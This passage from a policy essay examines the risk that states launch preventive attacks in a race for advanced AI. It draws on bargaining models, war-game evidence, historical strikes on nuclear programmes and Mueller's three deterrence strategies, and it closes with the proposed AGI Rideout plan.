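Models of this kind show when an attack would be rational, but not how likely it is. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) addresses likelihood by identifying the variables that push leaders towards preventive war and applying that framework to three scenarios.

They found that the danger rises most if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive economic growth and a decisive military advantage. It rises further if leaders also expect the change to be fast and the first country's lead to last. The size, speed and permanence of a power shift are also what matter in the bargaining models.

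Burdette and Demelash judged war unlikely overall. They also found that a state would be more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop another state from getting one. They repeated this conclusion in a revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. It makes sense, because a state that already had AGI would know what it stood to lose and might have new weapons to protect it, while a state that was behind would have to act on a forecast and attack a stronger opponent.

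If they are right, China has to worry about success as well as failure, because a fast follower about to catch up could become a target for the leader. The small size of the American arsenal helped prevent such an attack in the 1940s, but a future president might have far better weapons.

A little evidence from exercises suggests that beliefs about AGI affect how aggressive people become. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on RAND exercises about how the US government should respond to the development of AGI. Participants who thought AGI would give the first country a lasting edge recommended a more aggressive response, which the government could carry out only by cutting short its usual procedures. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which states that had fallen behind regularly went to war. People take more risks in a game than they would with real lives, so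 these exercises are weak evidence of how often governments would attack. They do suggest that fear of missing a deadline could lead officials to skip the discussions in which someone might object.

A rival's response depends on what it fears as well as how much. Mueller lists four capabilities that people expect from AGI: weapons nobody can defend against, defences that make a country safe from nuclear attack, explosive economic growth, and the power to manipulate other countries' politics. A government that feared only faster American growth could spend years investing, trading and copying American technology before it had to consider force, but it would have far less time if it expected the United States to have an effective missile shield next year.

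This creates a dilemma for anyone who advises governments. In response to Burdette and Demelash's work, Import AI, a newsletter about AI research, asked whether experts should tell policymakers how much AI could change the world or mostly keep quiet and hope that powerful AI turns out to be stabilising. Informed leaders could prepare and negotiate, but they might also become frightened enough to attack. Silence would not keep them calm for long, because companies advertise their progress and governments have their own analysts. Leaders who learned of the danger late would have less time to respond peacefully.

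### Preventive attacks on nuclear programmes

Nuclear programmes offer the closest record of how governments behave when they expect a rival to gain a dangerous technology. Israel has attacked such programmes several times. In June 1981 its aircraft destroyed the Osirak reactor near Baghdad before it began operating. Iraq could do little in response, but it later secretly pursued a bomb by enriching uranium. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors found a much larger programme than they had expected. In 2007 Israel destroyed a reactor in Syria, which neither retaliated nor rebuilt it. Israel did not admit the attack for more than a decade.

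Iran's programme was larger and more scattered, and some of it was deep underground. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed its main sites. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), published in November, says that efforts to destroy Iran's facilities and force it to negotiate away its programme had still not succeeded. The three cases suggest that an attack works best against one visible building that the owner cannot easily replace. They are weak evidence about deterrence, because none of the three countries had nuclear weapons to respond with.

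The United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s and decided against it. In 1963 the Kennedy administration asked whether the Soviet Union might cooperate against the programme, but Khrushchev was not interested. In September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers concluded that they would rather let China test a bomb than launch an unprovoked attack. China held its first test the following month.

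American officials had doubted that the attack was worth it. A State Department study argued that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power enough to justify the risks, and that China could rebuild. Analysts also wrongly expected China's first bomb to use plutonium rather than enriched uranium, so an attack based on their picture of the programme might have missed the most important parts of it. In 1969, while fighting China on their shared border, the Soviet Union hinted that it might bomb Chinese nuclear sites, but it did not do so either.

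A Chinese attack on American AI would be harder than any attack governments have carried out. The target would be a nuclear superpower with many companies and data centres, and Mueller thinks crippling it by physical force would take more than "a few low-casualty pinpricks". An American attack on Chinese AI might face fewer targets but would also risk nuclear retaliation. But no government that considered bombing a reactor thought the reactor would let its owner control the world. If leaders believed this about AI, they might accept dangers that Johnson would not.

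### Three ways to avert an attack

Mueller sorts the ways to discourage a preventive attack into three strategies. The first, "protect and preempt", makes an attack less likely to succeed. The leading state can guard its data centres and laboratories, hide some of them, and spread the work out so that the project can survive any single loss. In the earlier example, a rival that put the chance of domination at 30% would attack, but it would steal instead if protection cut an attack's effectiveness from 80% to 40%.

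The strategy's main disadvantage is its expense, most of which comes at the start and falls on companies that may not see the need. There are also many possible targets, and protecting most of them may achieve little if a rival can attack one of the others. Poor odds will not deter a rival from an attack that has almost no downside. If a covert operation has a downside of 0.1 for the rival and a 1% chance of saving it from an expected loss of 20, it is worth trying. The "preempt" part of the strategy involves destroying the rival's means of attack before it can use them, which could start the war that the strategy is meant to prevent.

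A leading state can also "threaten and respond" to deter attacks. American nuclear and conventional forces probably do a lot to deter a large attack on American data centres, but few people would expect a nuclear response to a small cyberattack. A threat to damage China's AI industry in return might not be enough either, because a China that expected to lose the race might welcome an exchange that wrecked both countries' projects. Rehman and colleagues compare this to chess, where a losing player may gladly give up a rook to take the opponent's queen.

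Threats of retaliation also depend on identifying the attacker. A rival could not bomb American data centres anonymously, but it might hope to keep sabotage secret and so might not fear retaliation. The attacks that are easiest to hide usually do the least damage, which limits the danger but also makes them more tempting.

The third strategy, "reassure and reward", makes not attacking more attractive. Leaders weigh an attack against the future they expect without one. Mueller gives the example of Japan in 1941, when strategic desperation led the government into a disastrous war. The United States could offer China joint AI projects, technology or more openness. Mueller thinks rewards work best if they are long-lasting and depend on good behaviour, since a one-time reward gives the receiver no reason to behave well afterwards. He is doubtful that reassurance alone would work between Washington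 and Beijing at present, and expects it to work better with other countries.

These strategies can work against each other. A state can reassure a rival by leaving it able to punish the state later, as two nuclear powers do. If American data centres stay open to attack, China might worry less about what the United States will do with powerful AI, because it could still destroy much of the system if Washington became aggressive. But the same weakness would make it easier for China to attack now. Protecting the data centres thoroughly would discourage an immediate attack, but it would also remove one of the few things that could make American promises believable later. A chip deposit abroad, like the one Patell and Guest propose, has the same problem.

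Sharing technology may make a rival less suspicious, but it can also make the rival better at attacking. The forces needed for retaliation can look like preparations for a first strike. Mueller therefore favours measures that help one strategy without harming the others, such as getting better at tracing secret attacks. The ability to recover from an attack also doesn't directly threaten anyone, but it would weaken any reassurance that China took from American vulnerability.

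In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) developed this preference into a plan inspired by the changes that steadied the Cold War nuclear rivalry. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and prepare defences against its adversaries' new military uses of AI, without trying to win the race at all costs or to slow it down. The aim would be to avoid disaster whatever happened and to leave American leaders as many choices as possible.

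The plan is almost the reverse of MAIM, which depends on AI projects staying easy to damage. China could follow a similar plan, hardening its networks and essential industries as well as its nuclear forces, but this would help only if its defences could keep up with American AI. If American resilience grew much faster than China's, Chinese leaders might see it as preparation for a conflict in which only China could be hurt.

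Like Winter-Levy and Lalwani, Mueller advises a leading state not to exaggerate what AI will do for its armed forces. The US government would find this hard because AI companies are much louder on the subject and have strong reasons to impress investors.
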